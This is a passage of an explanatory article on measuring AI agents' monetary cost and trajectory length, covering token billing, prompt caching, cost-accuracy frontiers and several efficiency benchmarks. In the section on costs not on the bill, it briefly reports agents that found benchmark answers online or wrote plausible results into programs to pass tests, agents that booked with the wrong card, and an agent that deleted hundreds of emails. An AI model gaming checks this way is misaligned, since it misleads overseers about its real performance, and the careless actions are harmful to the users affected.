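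Checker errors also distort measures of resource use. For example, when a checker fails to record some successes, it inflates the agent's cost per success. The rule-based WebArena checks in the table above would overstate this cost by 79% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 13% for Qwen2.5-VL. If Claude's true cost per success were a quarter lower than Qwen's, Qwen would still appear cheaper in the recorded figures.

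## What does a run cost, and how does counting cost change the ranking?

Providers charge for an attempt whether or not the agent succeeds. The bill for one attempt is

$$C = p_{\text{in}}T_{\text{in}} + p_{\text{write}}T_{\text{write}} + p_{\text{read}}T_{\text{read}} + p_{\text{out}}T_{\text{out}}$$

where each $T$ is a number of tokens and each $p$ is the price of one such token. The four kinds are ordinary input, input written to storage, input read from storage, and output, which usually includes hidden reasoning. Output costs the most per token and stored input the least.

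Input makes up most of an agent's bill. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested eight models on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, in which agents repair faults in real software projects, with four attempts per task. An attempt used about 1,200 times as many tokens as a multi-turn chat about code, mainly because the harness resends the conversation in every round.

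### Why cost can grow faster than length

Suppose the instructions, tool list and request take up $b$ tokens, and each round adds $d$ tokens of output and observations. In round $i$, the model reads the original $b$ tokens plus everything the previous $i-1$ rounds added. Over $n$ rounds, it reads

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl(b + d(i-1)\bigr) = nb + \frac{d\,n(n-1)}{2}$$

With $b = 2{,}000$ and $d = 500$, the model reads 42,500 tokens in a run of 10 rounds and 277,500 in a run of 30, about 6.5 times as many for three times the rounds. If each round adds about the same amount, the growth of input is quadratic, though Bai and colleagues call it "exponential", and doubling the length of an already long run nearly quadruples the number of tokens read.

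This also means the average number of rounds can be a poor guide to cost. An agent that takes 10 rounds on half its tasks and 50 on the other half averages 30 rounds but reads 377,500 tokens per task, 36% more than an agent that always takes 30.

### What caching and shorter histories change

Providers discount text they have stored from an earlier request (*prompt caching*) only if the later request begins with exactly the same text. If something near the start changes, such as a timestamp, the provider charges full price to process everything after it again.

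*Don't Break the Cache* (Lumer, Nizar and colleagues, 2026) measured how much caching saved on agents that answered research questions by searching the web. It compared working caches with one deliberately broken by a new identifier at the start of the prompt. Caching cut the cost by about 80% for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, but by only 41% to 46% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Where caching saves 80%, a misplaced timestamp that breaks the cache can make the same agent cost five times as much. The savings came mostly from a fixed set of instructions 10,000 tokens long, so an agent with short instructions and few rounds would save less. The researchers filled the caches before the measured sessions and recorded that cost separately.

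A harness can also shorten the history, which is often called *context compaction*. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) tested two methods on SWE-bench Verified. One replaced every observation older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder, and the other had a model summarise the older turns. With Qwen3-Coder 480B, placeholders cut the cost per task from $1.29 to $0.61 and summaries to $0.64, while the success rate stayed between 53% and 55%. With Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, both methods also cut the cost by more than half, but the success rate fell from 40.4% to 36.4% with placeholders and 31.4% with summaries. Compaction can also remove instructions, as happened to the agent that deleted hundreds of emails.

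The two savings can work against each other. The table extends the example above, with ordinary input at $2 per million tokens, cached input at $0.20, and no extra charge for storage. Observations make up 84% of each round, roughly the share Lindenbauer and colleagues measured, and the harness removes observations more than ten rounds old.

| Rounds | Full history, no cache | Full history, cached | Old observations removed, no cache | Old observations removed, cached |
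|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.09 | $0.02 | $0.09 | $0.02 |
| 30 | $0.56 | $0.09 | $0.40 | $0.22 |
| 100 | $5.35 | $0.63 | $1.99 | $1.01 |

Without a cache, removing old observations cuts the cost of 100 rounds by 63%. With a cache, it raises the cost by 61%, because the harness changes the stored text in every round and the provider has to process the ten most recent turns again at full price. Removing observations less often, in larger batches, would avoid much of this increase.

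Caching lowers the price of each reread token but doesn't stop the quadratic growth. In the cached 30-round run with its full history, rereading still accounts for 61% of the input cost. Bai and colleagues found the same pattern in a closer study of Claude Sonnet 4.5, where cached input was the largest part of the cost at every stage of the work.

### A low list price can still mean a high bill

A lower price per million tokens does not always make a model cheaper to run. In *The Price Reversal Phenomenon*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared eight reasoning models on nine sets of tasks. In 21.8% of the comparisons between two models, the one with the lower list price cost more in total, by a factor of up to 28. In a revised version of the paper, with 12 sets of tasks that include agent work, the share was 32%.

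Counting cost can reverse a ranking because models use very different numbers of tokens for the same work. In the tests by Bai and colleagues, Kimi-K2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each used over 1.5 million more tokens per task than GPT-5. The models ranked in much the same order on the 230 tasks that all eight solved, so the gap wasn't due to some models attempting harder problems. On the 100 tasks that all eight failed, GPT-5 used less than half a million more tokens than on the solved ones, while Kimi-K2 used about two million more. An agent that doesn't recognise when it can't solve a task can therefore be especially expensive on the tasks it fails.

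Costs also vary between attempts by the same agent at the same task. The most expensive of four attempts typically cost about twice as much as the cheapest, and in extreme cases one attempt used 30 times as many tokens as another. A cost measured on one attempt per task therefore needs a margin of error, as a success rate does. Bai and colleagues also asked agents to inspect each task and predict their own token use. The predictions were usually too low, and their correlation with actual use was never above 0.39.

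### Simple agents with several tries

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) is the main source of the argument that agent tests should control for cost. Its starting point is that an agent can often raise its accuracy just by trying more times. AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, solved almost no problems with one try each, over 15% with 1,000 tries and over 30% with a million. If a leaderboard ignores cost, a developer can reach the top by spending more, without having a better idea.

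Kapoor and colleagues tested this on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems that come with example tests. They ran three published agents. LDB debugs a failed program by following its execution, Reflexion has the model write down what went wrong before it tries again, and LATS searches a tree of alternative solutions. They compared these agents with three much simpler ones:

- *Retry* asks GPT-4 again, up to five times in total, if its program fails the example tests.
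- *Warming* does the same but makes the model's output more random on later tries.
- *Escalation* starts with a small, cheap model and moves to a more expensive one after each failure, ending with GPT-4.

The table gives average accuracy and the total cost of all 164 problems, over five runs.

| Agent | Accuracy | Cost | Cheaper agent that is at least as accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, one try | 73.9% | $0.05 | None |
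| Escalation | 85.0% | $0.27 | None |
| GPT-4, one try | 89.6% | $1.93 | None |
| LDB (GPT-4 writes, GPT-3.5 debugs) | 91.0% | $2.19 | None |
| Warming | 93.2% | $2.45 | None |
| Retry | 92.0% | $2.51 | Warming |
| Reflexion (GPT-4) | 87.8% | $3.90 | GPT-4, one try |
| LDB (GPT-4) | 93.3% | $6.36 | None |
| LATS (GPT-4) | 88.0% | $134.50 | GPT-4, one try |

The six agents marked "None" form the *Pareto frontier*, the set of agents that no other agent beats on accuracy or cost without being worse on the other. Someone who cares only about these two measures has no reason to choose any other agent. LATS cost 55 times as much as warming and solved fewer problems than GPT-4 did in a single try.

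LDB with GPT-4 is on the frontier only because its average accuracy is 0.1 percentage points higher than warming's. Over the five runs, LDB's accuracy ranged from 92.1% to 94.5% and warming's from 92.1% to 93.9%, so the lead is too small to show that LDB is more accurate. Kapoor and colleagues count one agent as beating another only if the difference is significant.

The frontier also includes mixtures of agents, which makes it harder to reach. Sending a random 76% of the problems to the warming agent and the rest to the escalation agent would cost about $1.93, the same as GPT-4 with one try, and would solve about 91.2% of them, compared with GPT-4's 89.6%. With mixtures included, GPT-4 with one try and the cheaper version of LDB are no longer on the frontier.

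Repeated tries are unusually helpful on HumanEval, because the agent can use the example tests to detect when it has failed. An email agent has no such tests, and trying again doesn't unsend the first message. Kapoor and colleagues also accept that planning and debugging may help on harder programming tasks. But their comparison raises a problem that isn't specific to HumanEval. If a complicated agent makes ten model calls and a simple one makes one, the complicated agent's higher score could come from its design or from the nine extra calls. To find out which, researchers have to give the simple agent a similar budget.

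### Spending money once to save it on every run

Measuring cost also lets developers design cheaper agents. Kapoor and colleagues tried this on HotPotQA, whose questions require information from several Wikipedia articles. They used DSPy, a framework that improves a model's prompt by adding worked examples. Its standard methods added as many as eight examples, and the user pays for the model to read them on every question. The researchers instead searched for settings and examples that kept accuracy high with fewer tokens.

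With GPT-3.5, the cost of 100 questions fell from about $0.38 to $0.17, and the agent found all the required articles for 51% of questions, against 47% and 50% with the two standard methods. With Llama-3-70B, the cost fell from about $0.65 to $0.37, and the agent found all the articles for 60% of questions instead of 62%. The optimisation search cost $2.71 for GPT-3.5 and $3.84 for Llama, and it recovered its cost after about 1,300 questions when compared with the standard method that was cheapest to set up. A developer would therefore lose money on this kind of optimisation over a few hundred runs but save thousands of dollars over a million.

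### A $232 shopping test

LATS was no better value for money on WebShop. *Fleet of Agents* (Potamitis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) compared it with several other methods on 50 of the shopping tasks, using GPT-3.5 for every method. The score is WebShop's average reward out of 100, not its success rate, and the cost is the total for all 50 tasks.

| Method | Average score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Act (chooses actions without written reasoning) | 58.1 | $0.10 |
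| ReAct | 48.7 | $0.17 |
| LASER | 57.2 | $0.41 |
| Reflexion | 56.3 | $0.65 |
| Fleet of Agents | 75.6 | $1.68 |
| LATS | 66.1 | $232.27 |

Fleet of Agents, a method by Potamitis and colleagues, runs several copies of an agent at once. After a few steps, it estimates how promising each copy's position is, then duplicates the better copies and drops the worse ones. It can also return a copy to an earlier position. The number of copies and steps is fixed, so the cost is fairly predictable, whereas a tree search can keep adding branches.

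LATS cost $4.65 per shopping task, compared with about 3 cents for Fleet of Agents and a fifth of a cent for Act. LATS would rank second by score alone, but only Act and Fleet of Agents are on the Pareto frontier of score and cost. ReAct, Reflexion and LASER all cost more than Act and scored lower.

Differences of a point or two among the cheap methods are unreliable on 50 tasks, but chance explains little of a cost ratio of 138. Fleet of Agents used the same prompts as LATS, which makes their costs easier to compare. Both methods benefit from a simulated shop, where an agent can explore several paths before committing to a purchase. This would be harder in a mailbox, where the agent can't undo every action.

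### The same comparison on a larger scale

The largest effort of this kind is the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), which several of the researchers behind *AI Agents That Matter* built with a larger team. Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) report 21,730 runs with nine models on nine benchmarks covering programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The runs cost about $40,000 in total, an average of less than $2 each.

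The most expensive model was on the frontier of accuracy and cost in only one of the nine benchmarks. On average, a benchmark's frontier included fewer than a third of the models. Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the cheapest, was on the frontier most often, in seven of the nine.

However, an agent on the frontier isn't necessarily worth using. The cheapest agent in a test is always on it, however rarely it succeeds, unless another agent costs the same and does better. HAL's charts also include the option of using no agent, at zero cost and zero accuracy. That accuracy is too low for the original τ-bench airline tasks, where the idle agent scores 38%. If the charts used that figure, no paid agent scoring below 38% would be on the frontier.

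The leaderboard listed 26,597 runs in a November 2026 copy of Princeton University's *HAL* site. The team has paused adding new models while it works on measuring reliability, so the entries are mostly for models from 2025 and are a poor guide to which agent to buy today. They still show how much costs can differ at similar scores. Each cost below is for one run through the whole benchmark.

| Benchmark | Model and harness | Score | Cost |
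|---|---|---|---|
| SciCode (scientific programming) | o4-mini, low effort, no tools | 9.2% | $1.74 |
| SciCode | o3, with tools | 9.2% | $111.11 |
| τ-bench airline | o4-mini, high effort, tool-calling harness | 56.0% | $11.36 |
| τ-bench airline | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, general harness | 56.0% | $42.11 |
| τ-bench airline | Claude Opus 4.1, general harness | 54.0% | $180.49 |
| Online Mind2Web (web browsing) | GPT-5, SeeAct | 42.3% | $171.07 |
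| Online Mind2Web | Claude Sonnet 4, Browser-Use | 40.0% | $1,577.26 |

The two Online Mind2Web results differ ninefold in cost but by only two percentage points in accuracy, and Kapoor and colleagues present them as an example of how much the harness matters. But the two agents also use different models, so the harness may account for only part of the difference. Their other comparisons keep the model fixed. A harness built for the benchmark did better than a general one in 9 of 12 cases on CORE-Bench, which asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers, and in 11 of 12 on a small version of SWE-bench Verified. However, the general harness was cheaper in 20 of those 24 cases.

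A later result on CORE-Bench shows that a new harness can also change what a benchmark appears to measure. Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest with the benchmark's own harness, at 51.1% for $412. Claude Opus 4.5, running in Anthropic's Claude Code, then scored 77.8% for $87, which rose to 95.5% after people corrected grading errors. The team declared the benchmark solved and reports that Opus 4.5 did far worse in the old harness.

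### Paying for more thought

Running a model at higher reasoning effort also costs more. HAL compared lower and higher settings in 36 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and the higher setting gave equal or lower accuracy in 21 of them. The paper's abstract describes higher effort as reducing accuracy in the majority of runs, but this count doesn't establish that because it includes ties. For the Claude models, "high" meant a budget of only 4,096 tokens, so the result may not apply to models that reason for much longer.

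Spending more sometimes raises the success rate. On USACO, a set of competitive programming problems, o4-mini solved 53.1% at low effort for $24.60 and 64.8% at high effort for $77.28. Each percentage point cost about 46 cents at low effort, and each additional point cost about $4.50. Higher effort can also reduce the total cost. On the small SWE-bench test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 72% for $464 at high effort and 68% for $506 without it, perhaps because better early decisions made some later rounds unnecessary.

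Evaluation budgets limit how many such comparisons anyone can make. The HAL team did not run Claude Opus 4.1 on Online Mind2Web because they expected it to cost about $20,000. *AI Agents That Matter* gives the example of SWE-Agent, whose designers capped spending at $4 per task. At that cap, one run of the full SWE-bench, which has more than 2,000 tasks, could cost over $8,000. High costs are probably one reason researchers so often run each task once and publish no margin of error.

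### Costs that are not on the bill

The HAL team also used language models to search agents' logs for specific behaviours, and checked a sample of the results by hand. In eight cases on AssistantBench, a test of web research, agents found the benchmark's answers online, either in the published dataset or in a paper. On CORE-Bench and SciCode, some agents wrote plausible results directly into their programs to pass the tests. Looking up or inventing an answer can cost much less than working it out, so these shortcuts may make an agent look more accurate and cheaper to run than it is.

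In the airline tests, some agents booked flights with the wrong credit card. The tokens for such a booking cost the same as for a correct one, but the customer or the airline would have to pay to correct the mistake. A web-browsing test gives the same score of 0 to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's card number while trying. A buyer has to add the cost of such mistakes separately.

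### What happens when prices change

Model prices change so quickly that a dollar figure can be out of date within months. The price of OpenAI's o3 fell by 80% after its release. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), a study of model prices, found that reasoning models went from costing 83 times as much as other models to about half as much within two quarters, largely because of competition from DeepSeek-R1. Companies may also charge different prices to run the same open model.

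Price changes affect some comparisons less than others. Kapoor and colleagues repeated their HumanEval tests with an older version of GPT-4 that cost three times as much per input token. With that model, LATS cost $360 and warming cost $3.88. Both costs had changed, but warming was still far cheaper and more accurate. When two agents use the same model, a price cut lowers both costs, and their ratio stays about the same unless input and output prices change by different percentages.

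Cost comparisons between models are less stable, because prices can change while the agents stay the same. In WebMall, the outline-reading agents built on GPT-5.4 and Qwen 3.6 Plus did equally well on cheapest-product tasks, at average costs of $0.40 and $0.09 per task. If GPT-5.4's prices fell by 80%, as o3's did, its agent would cost $0.08 per task and become the cheaper of the two.

Kapoor and colleagues therefore recommend publishing input and output token counts alongside dollar costs, so that readers can recalculate the cost at current prices. Token counts alone are not enough, because they aren't comparable between companies. In HAL, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens in three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars in only one. Multiplying each model's token counts by that model's prices avoids this problem.

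The recommendation needs an update for caching. In the example above, the 277,500 input tokens of a 30-round run could cost 56 cents or 9 cents, depending on caching. The counts have to show cached input separately, as TAE-Bench's five token counts do.

### When is it reasonable to ignore cost?

A researcher may want to know whether any agent can do a task at all, regardless of cost. If an agent can find a serious software flaw for $10,000, that is worth knowing even if nobody would routinely pay that much, and the price may soon fall.

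Kapoor and colleagues partly agree. They distinguish *model evaluation*, in which researchers ask what makes models better, from *downstream evaluation*, in which someone decides what to use in a product. They think dollar prices are a poor measure for model evaluation, because prices change over time and favour companies that can run models cheaply at scale. Researchers can compare the amount of computing used instead. Without some control of this kind, they can't tell whether a method is better or just made more tries.

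Buyers care about price, and technical substitutes for it can mislead them. When Mistral released Mixtral 8x22B, it published a chart that used the number of active parameters (those used to process each token) to stand for cost. By that measure, its earlier Mixtral 8x7B cost about the same as Llama 2 13B, but one provider was charging twice as much for Mixtral.

Even a correct dollar figure can mislead a buyer if the test uses the agent differently. In the NovelQA benchmark, a model answers questions about whole novels and receives all the questions about a novel at once. Kapoor and colleagues ran GPT-4 on it in two ways, once with the entire text of each novel and once with only the relevant passages, found by searching the text. GPT-4 answered about 68% of the questions correctly both ways, and the full benchmark cost $99.80 with the whole novels and $52.80 with the passages. But readers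 tend to ask one question at a time. For a single question about a new novel, using the whole text cost $1.12 and searching cost 5 cents, so the difference grew from about twofold to 22-fold. Prompt caching would now narrow that gap for a reader who asks several questions in quick succession, but not for one who returns a week later, after the stored text has expired.

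## What does the length of a trajectory show, and when is longer better?

A long trajectory usually costs more to run than a short one, but its length can also reflect how the agent works, such as whether it went straight to the right folder or opened every message first.

The simplest measure of trajectory length is the average number of tool calls per task. As the EmailBench results showed, an agent can have a low average because it often fails without attempting the task. Counting only successful attempts avoids this, but a tester also needs to know roughly how many calls the task requires, since twelve may be wasteful for filing one email but efficient for auditing 32 receipts.

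### Dividing by the shortest route

Researchers who test robots met this problem earlier. For agents that have to travel to a goal, *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (2018) recommended *success weighted by path length*, or SPL, as the main measure. Each attempt first gets a score:

$$\text{score} = s \times \min\left(1, \frac{d}{t}\right)$$

Here $s$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, $d$ is the shortest distance to the goal, and $t$ is the distance the robot travelled. SPL is the average score over all attempts. A robot that travels 20 metres to reach a goal 10 metres away scores 0.5 for that attempt, while a failed attempt scores 0 regardless of its length.

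*SmallPlan* (2025), which uses the measure for robot path planning, repeats three cases from the original 2018 paper. A robot that succeeds half the time, always by the shortest route, has an SPL of 0.5. So does a robot that always succeeds but travels twice as far as necessary. A robot that succeeds half the time and travels twice as far as necessary has an SPL of 0.25. The first two robots would suit different jobs, so a report still has to give the success rate alongside the SPL. The 2018 paper also suggested reporting the spread of the length ratios, the number of collisions and the energy used.

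If path length is counted in tool calls instead of metres, the agent that filed Beck's message in three calls would score 1. The agent that opened all fifty messages and moved the wrong one first would need about 55 calls and score 3/55, or about 0.05.

The formula works less well for tool calls than for distances in metres. A program can calculate the shortest path on a map, but the reference for office work is usually a route that a person or program happened to take, and a better one may exist. Suppose the reference takes ten calls but a short script would do the job in four. An agent that takes ten calls and an agent that writes the script both score 1, because using fewer calls than the reference doesn't raise the score.

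The amount of work done in one call also varies. GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro both answered one TAE-Bench task correctly. GPT-6 Astra encoded the problem, solved it and saved the result in a single Python call, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro spread the same work over eight calls, with some extra checks.

Success weighted by path length (SPL) has known faults even for robots. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL doesn't penalize turning on the spot, and that short routes leave less room for error than long ones. If SPL is calculated from tool calls, one unnecessary call lowers the score to 0.75 on a three-call task but only to 0.97 on a 30-call task, so scores on short tasks aren't comparable with scores on long ones. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) adds that the shortest path can be slower than a longer one with gentler turns. A count of tool calls likewise leaves out the time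 an agent spends thinking between them.

Some tests check whether the agent took the expected route, whatever its length. In *TRAJECT-Bench*, He, Dai and colleagues (2025) compare an agent's choice of tools, their arguments and, where it matters, their order with a reference of three to more than ten tools. To make this fair, they removed tools that duplicated others. In a real mailbox, where several tools often do the same job, the method would count valid alternatives as errors.

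### Which calls found something new?

Liu and colleagues designed TAE-Bench to judge tool calls by what they produce. Its 191 tasks use documents, spreadsheets, images, audio and code. In 148 *routine* tasks, the agent applies rules it has been given, such as a reimbursement policy. In the other 43, called *strategy* tasks, it has to work something out, such as which holiday calendar explains the hours recorded in a spreadsheet. Each of 27 models attempted every task, for a total of 5,157 runs.

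Three people solved each task independently. The researchers pooled what the solvers had found, checked each item against its source and arranged the results in an *evidence graph*. Each node is a fact, a rule, an intermediate result or a required state of the files, and has a program that detects it in the record of a run. Links show which nodes support which. In a receipt audit, for example, the receipt for claim C04 and the policy's rule on alcohol are two nodes that together support a third, the classification of the claim as alcohol. Either the receipt's text or a view of the photograph satisfies the receipt node. The graphs contain 11,846 nodes, or about 62 per task.

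A program then gives every tool call one of four labels:

- *Error*: the call failed.
- *Repeat*: the agent had already made a successful call with the same tool and the same arguments.
- *Effective*: the call was the first to produce the evidence for some node, or it prepared the way for such a call, for example by writing a script whose output contained the evidence.
- *Redundant*: the call worked but did neither of these things.

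The *effective interaction rate* is the average share of effective calls in an agent's successful runs:

$$\text{EIR} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \frac{U_i}{T_i}$$

where $M$ is the number of successful runs with at least one call, $T_i$ is the number of calls in run $i$, not counting the final submission, and $U_i$ is the number of those calls that were effective. On one task, GPT-6.1 Sol and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash both found the right answer. Two of Sol's three calls produced new evidence, a rate of 67%. DeepSeek made 15 calls, of which two produced new evidence, a rate of 13%.

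A high rate doesn't always mean a short run. An agent that learns one new fact from each of 40 calls has a rate of 100%, and so does an agent that finds all 40 facts with one script. A report should therefore give the number of calls along with the rate.

### Comparing agents on the same tasks

GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3.1-Pro each solved 28 of the 43 strategy tasks, but GPT-6 Astra averaged 26.2 calls and Kimi averaged 62.4. Their effective interaction rates on those tasks, meaning the share of calls that produced new evidence, were 52.4% and 33.9%.

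Averages like 26.2 and 62.4 include failed runs, which for a typical model in TAE-Bench take about twice as many rounds as successful ones. Liu and colleagues therefore also compared pairs of models from the same company on only the tasks both solved.

| Model A | Model B | Tasks both solved | Calls, A | Calls, B | EIR of A minus EIR of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.1 Terra | 158 | 15.2 | 18.9 | +8.2 points |
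| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 | 95 | 14.4 | 21.6 | +10.7 points |
| Gemini-4-Argon | Gemini-3.8-Flash | 105 | 16.4 | 36.0 | +28.9 points |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | 102 | 28.5 | 33.1 | +4.9 points |
| Qwen4-Max | Qwen3.8-Max | 127 | 26.6 | 26.8 | +4.0 points |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | Kimi-K3 | 127 | 27.0 | 29.7 | −2.6 points |

Chance could explain the difference in calls between the two Qwen models, but is an unlikely explanation for the other five.

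When an agent makes fewer calls, a larger share of them is usually effective, but not always. Kimi-K3.1-Pro makes fewer calls than Kimi-K3 and has a slightly lower share of effective calls, though the difference is small enough that it may be due to chance. The share can fall even when an agent improves. Suppose an agent makes ten calls, six of them effective, and then learns to gather with one call what used to take three effective ones. It now makes eight calls, four of them effective, so the share falls from 60% to 50% although the agent gathers the same evidence.

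Comparing the number of calls only on tasks that both models solve can reverse a conclusion. On strategy tasks, MiMo-V2.6-Pro averages 67.5 calls and MiMo-V2.6-Flash 49.1, which makes Pro look less efficient. On the tasks that both solve, Pro makes fewer calls. But 95 of those 102 tasks are routine, so this comparison is weak evidence about how the two models handle hard problems. The set of shared successes also shrinks as more models are compared, and only 18 of the 191 tasks were solved by all 27 models.

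According to the labels, redundant calls account for 82% of the difference between the two MiMo models on their shared tasks, while repeats and errors account for 8%. A developer who searched the logs only for failed and duplicated calls would therefore miss most of the difference.

### Calls or rounds?

A trajectory with fewer tool calls can take more rounds. On the 151 tasks that GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6.1 Sol all solved, Astra averaged 14.7 calls and 15.8 rounds, while Terra averaged 18.1 calls and 9.7 rounds because it often sent several calls at once. On the 158 tasks that Astra and Terra both solved, Terra made more calls but used about 65,000 fewer tokens per task.

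The same pattern holds across the benchmark. For each model, Liu and colleagues predicted the number of tokens in a run from either its number of rounds or its number of calls, and tested the predictions on tasks they had not used to fit them. Rounds were the better predictor for all 27 models. For the median model, rounds explained 93.5% of the variation in tokens (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 79.0% for calls. This is expected because the model rereads the conversation once per round, not once per call.

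In the median fit, token use grew with the number of rounds raised to the power 1.67, so a run with twice as many rounds used about 3.2 times as many tokens. The number of rounds is therefore a useful measure of length for roughly estimating token use.

### What the evidence graphs can miss

The three solvers can't anticipate every sensible approach, so a call that explores a useful idea outside the graph counts as redundant. The rate is also biased against careful agents, because a call that confirms something the agent already knows counts as redundant too. For example, if an agent reads a receipt's total with text recognition and then looks at the photograph to make sure, the second call is redundant.

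The graph can leave much of an agent's work uncounted, as one of the harder tasks shows. The agent had to work out the structure of a mesh from a picture. Kimi-K3.1-Pro built several candidate meshes, projected each one onto the image and measured the distance between the predicted and observed positions. The typical distance was 2 pixels for one candidate and about 13 for the others. The model submitted the right answer after 35 calls, only eight of which counted as effective. Kimi-K3 made 64 calls on the same task and submitted a candidate that contradicted its earlier measurements.

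The program can also credit a call wrongly, because it checks only whether the evidence appeared in the output, not whether the agent understood it. In one failed run, the agent had sound measurements of a slope but reported the uphill direction as the dip.

Liu and colleagues describe an audit that would measure both kinds of mistake. Two reviewers would label the calls without seeing the program's labels, and the program could miss at most 10% of the useful calls. Liu and colleagues report no error rates from the audit, so small differences between models in the effective interaction rate deserve little weight.

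### Asking people which route was more efficient

*RideWay* bases its standard of efficiency on human judgments. Its 58 tasks are in Chinese and involve booking and changing rides for a simulated customer. It counts tool calls separately from *turns* (messages to the customer) because an extra message makes the customer wait or answer again, while they may never notice an extra database lookup.

To set a reference for each task, three people did the agent's job themselves, and the researchers took the median number of calls and turns. Only effort above these medians counts as excess. The score for an attempt is

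$$U = S \times \lambda_{\text{tool}}^{\,e_{\text{tool}}} \times \lambda_{\text{turn}}^{\,e_{\text{turn}}}$$

where $S$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, and $e_{\text{tool}}$ and $e_{\text{turn}}$ are the numbers of excess calls and turns. The researchers estimated the two penalties from 320 comparisons in which a person read two successful attempts at the same task and chose the more efficient one, or called it a tie. They assumed that each excess call adds a cost $a$ and each excess turn a cost $b$, and that the probability of preferring attempt $i$ to attempt $j$ depends on the difference in total cost:

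$$P(i \text{ preferred to } j) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(C_j - C_i)}}, \qquad C = a\,e_{\text{tool}} + b\,e_{\text{turn}}$$

The best fit was $a = 0.12$ and $b = 0.24$, which gives $\lambda_{\text{tool}} = 0.88$ and $\lambda_{\text{turn}} = 0.78$. Each excess call therefore lowers the score by about 12%, and each excess turn by about 22%. The table applies these penalties to three successful attempts from the paper.

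| Task | Excess calls | Excess turns | Where the extra effort went | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride to a McDonald's | 18 | 0 | Searched for five wrong places before using the destination it had, and retried bookings | 0.11 |
| Airport pickup | 1 | 7 | Asked for the same address three times after the customer had told it to handle the matter | 0.16 |
| Three errands, then the airport | 4 | 6 | Asked again for a flight number, then cancelled and rebooked the first ride | 0.14 |

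Unlike SPL, this formula deducts the same percentage for an extra call on a short task as on a long one. It also penalizes large excesses heavily. The McDonald's ride took 25 calls against a reference of seven, so it would score 0.28 on a version of SPL based on calls.

The researchers tested the formula on 14 new tasks, using 75 comparisons in which the annotator had a preference. The formula predicted 78.7% of these preferences. When the two attempts differed in number of turns, it was right 90.6% of the time. It predicted the preference in all 41 pairs that differed by more than three turns, but in only seven of the 12 that differed by one to three. On the 22 pairs that differed only in tool calls, it was right half the time, no better than chance.

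The estimated penalties contribute little to the overall accuracy. Adding the excess calls and turns together predicts 77.3% of the preferences, and comparing turns first and using calls only to break ties predicts 80.0%. Preferring the attempt with fewer excess calls, regardless of turns, predicts only 39.4%. The researchers deliberately included pairs in which one attempt used more calls but fewer turns, and people often preferred that attempt.

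Two annotators who separately judged 23 pairs of attempts that differed only in their tool calls agreed on 78.3% of them, while the formula agreed with one annotator on 52.2% and with the other on 60.9%. The annotators were not choosing at random, and apparently saw something in the transcripts that the counts don't capture. In all 11 pairs where the annotator preferred the attempt with more calls, the researchers found that the extra calls did useful checking. For example, one agent planned a sightseeing trip with 28 calls, using 18 of them to check travel times between stops before it settled on an order. The formula ranked another attempt, with 20 calls, higher.

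This supports using excess turns to measure customer inconvenience, at least when the excess is large. It is evidence against treating each extra tool call as waste. Most of the judgments came from one annotator, and customers in other countries or services may tolerate more questions, so the penalties may differ elsewhere.

A score that combines success and effort can also make it unclear which of the two has changed. MiMo v2.5 Pro has the highest success rate of the 24 agents in *RideWay*, 87.4% over all the tasks, but ranks tenth on the efficiency score. That score covers only the 14 new tasks, where MiMo succeeded 78.6% of the time, so failures explain some of its drop in rank. Effort is easier to compare between GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 because both succeeded on 88.1% of attempts at the new tasks. Their successful attempts had average efficiency scores of 0.80 and 0.69, respectively.

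### When the shortest route isn't the cheapest

The measures so far treat all tool calls alike, but some tools cost more than others. *CostBench* (Qian, Su and colleagues, 2025) gives agents travel-planning tasks in which every tool has a price. A basic tool performs one step and costs a random amount between 15 and 25 units. A combined tool performs several consecutive steps in one call and costs the sum of their basic prices, plus or minus a small random amount. The agent sees all the prices and has to finish the task as cheaply as possible.

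If three basic tools cost 16, 18 and 17, or 51 in total, and the tool that combines them costs 51.1, three calls are slightly cheaper than one. A program finds the cheapest route with Dijkstra's algorithm, a standard shortest-path method, and uses the number of calls only to break ties.

On tasks with five steps, GPT-5 took the cheapest route 95.5% of the time and made 2.69 valid calls on average. Qwen3-8B made fewer, 2.18 on average, but took the cheapest route only 17.3% of the time. It also completed fewer tasks, 82.9% against 92.1%, which may partly explain why it made fewer calls. GPT-5's rate of taking the cheapest route fell to 74.8% on tasks with eight steps, and to 34.9% in the hardest setting where prices changed during the task. Both models are from 2025, and newer ones may do better.

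Counting how often an agent finds the cheapest route exaggerates how much it overspends. A five-step plan costs about 100 units by any sensible route, because the combined tools cost almost the same as the separate tools they replace. A simple rule that always picks the lowest price per step found the cheapest route only 10.8% of the time, but it overspent by an average of 0.27 units. An unnecessary call costs at least 15 units. DeepSeek-V3.1 overspent by 2.22 units on average, but by 0.20 when Qian and colleagues left out the runs with repeated or surplus calls.

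So in this test, avoiding unnecessary calls saved more than finding the best combination of necessary ones. That would change if one tool cost a hundred times as much as another. An agent might then be right to make twenty cheap searches before one expensive request, even though it would look wasteful if judged by its number of calls.

### When is a longer trajectory better?

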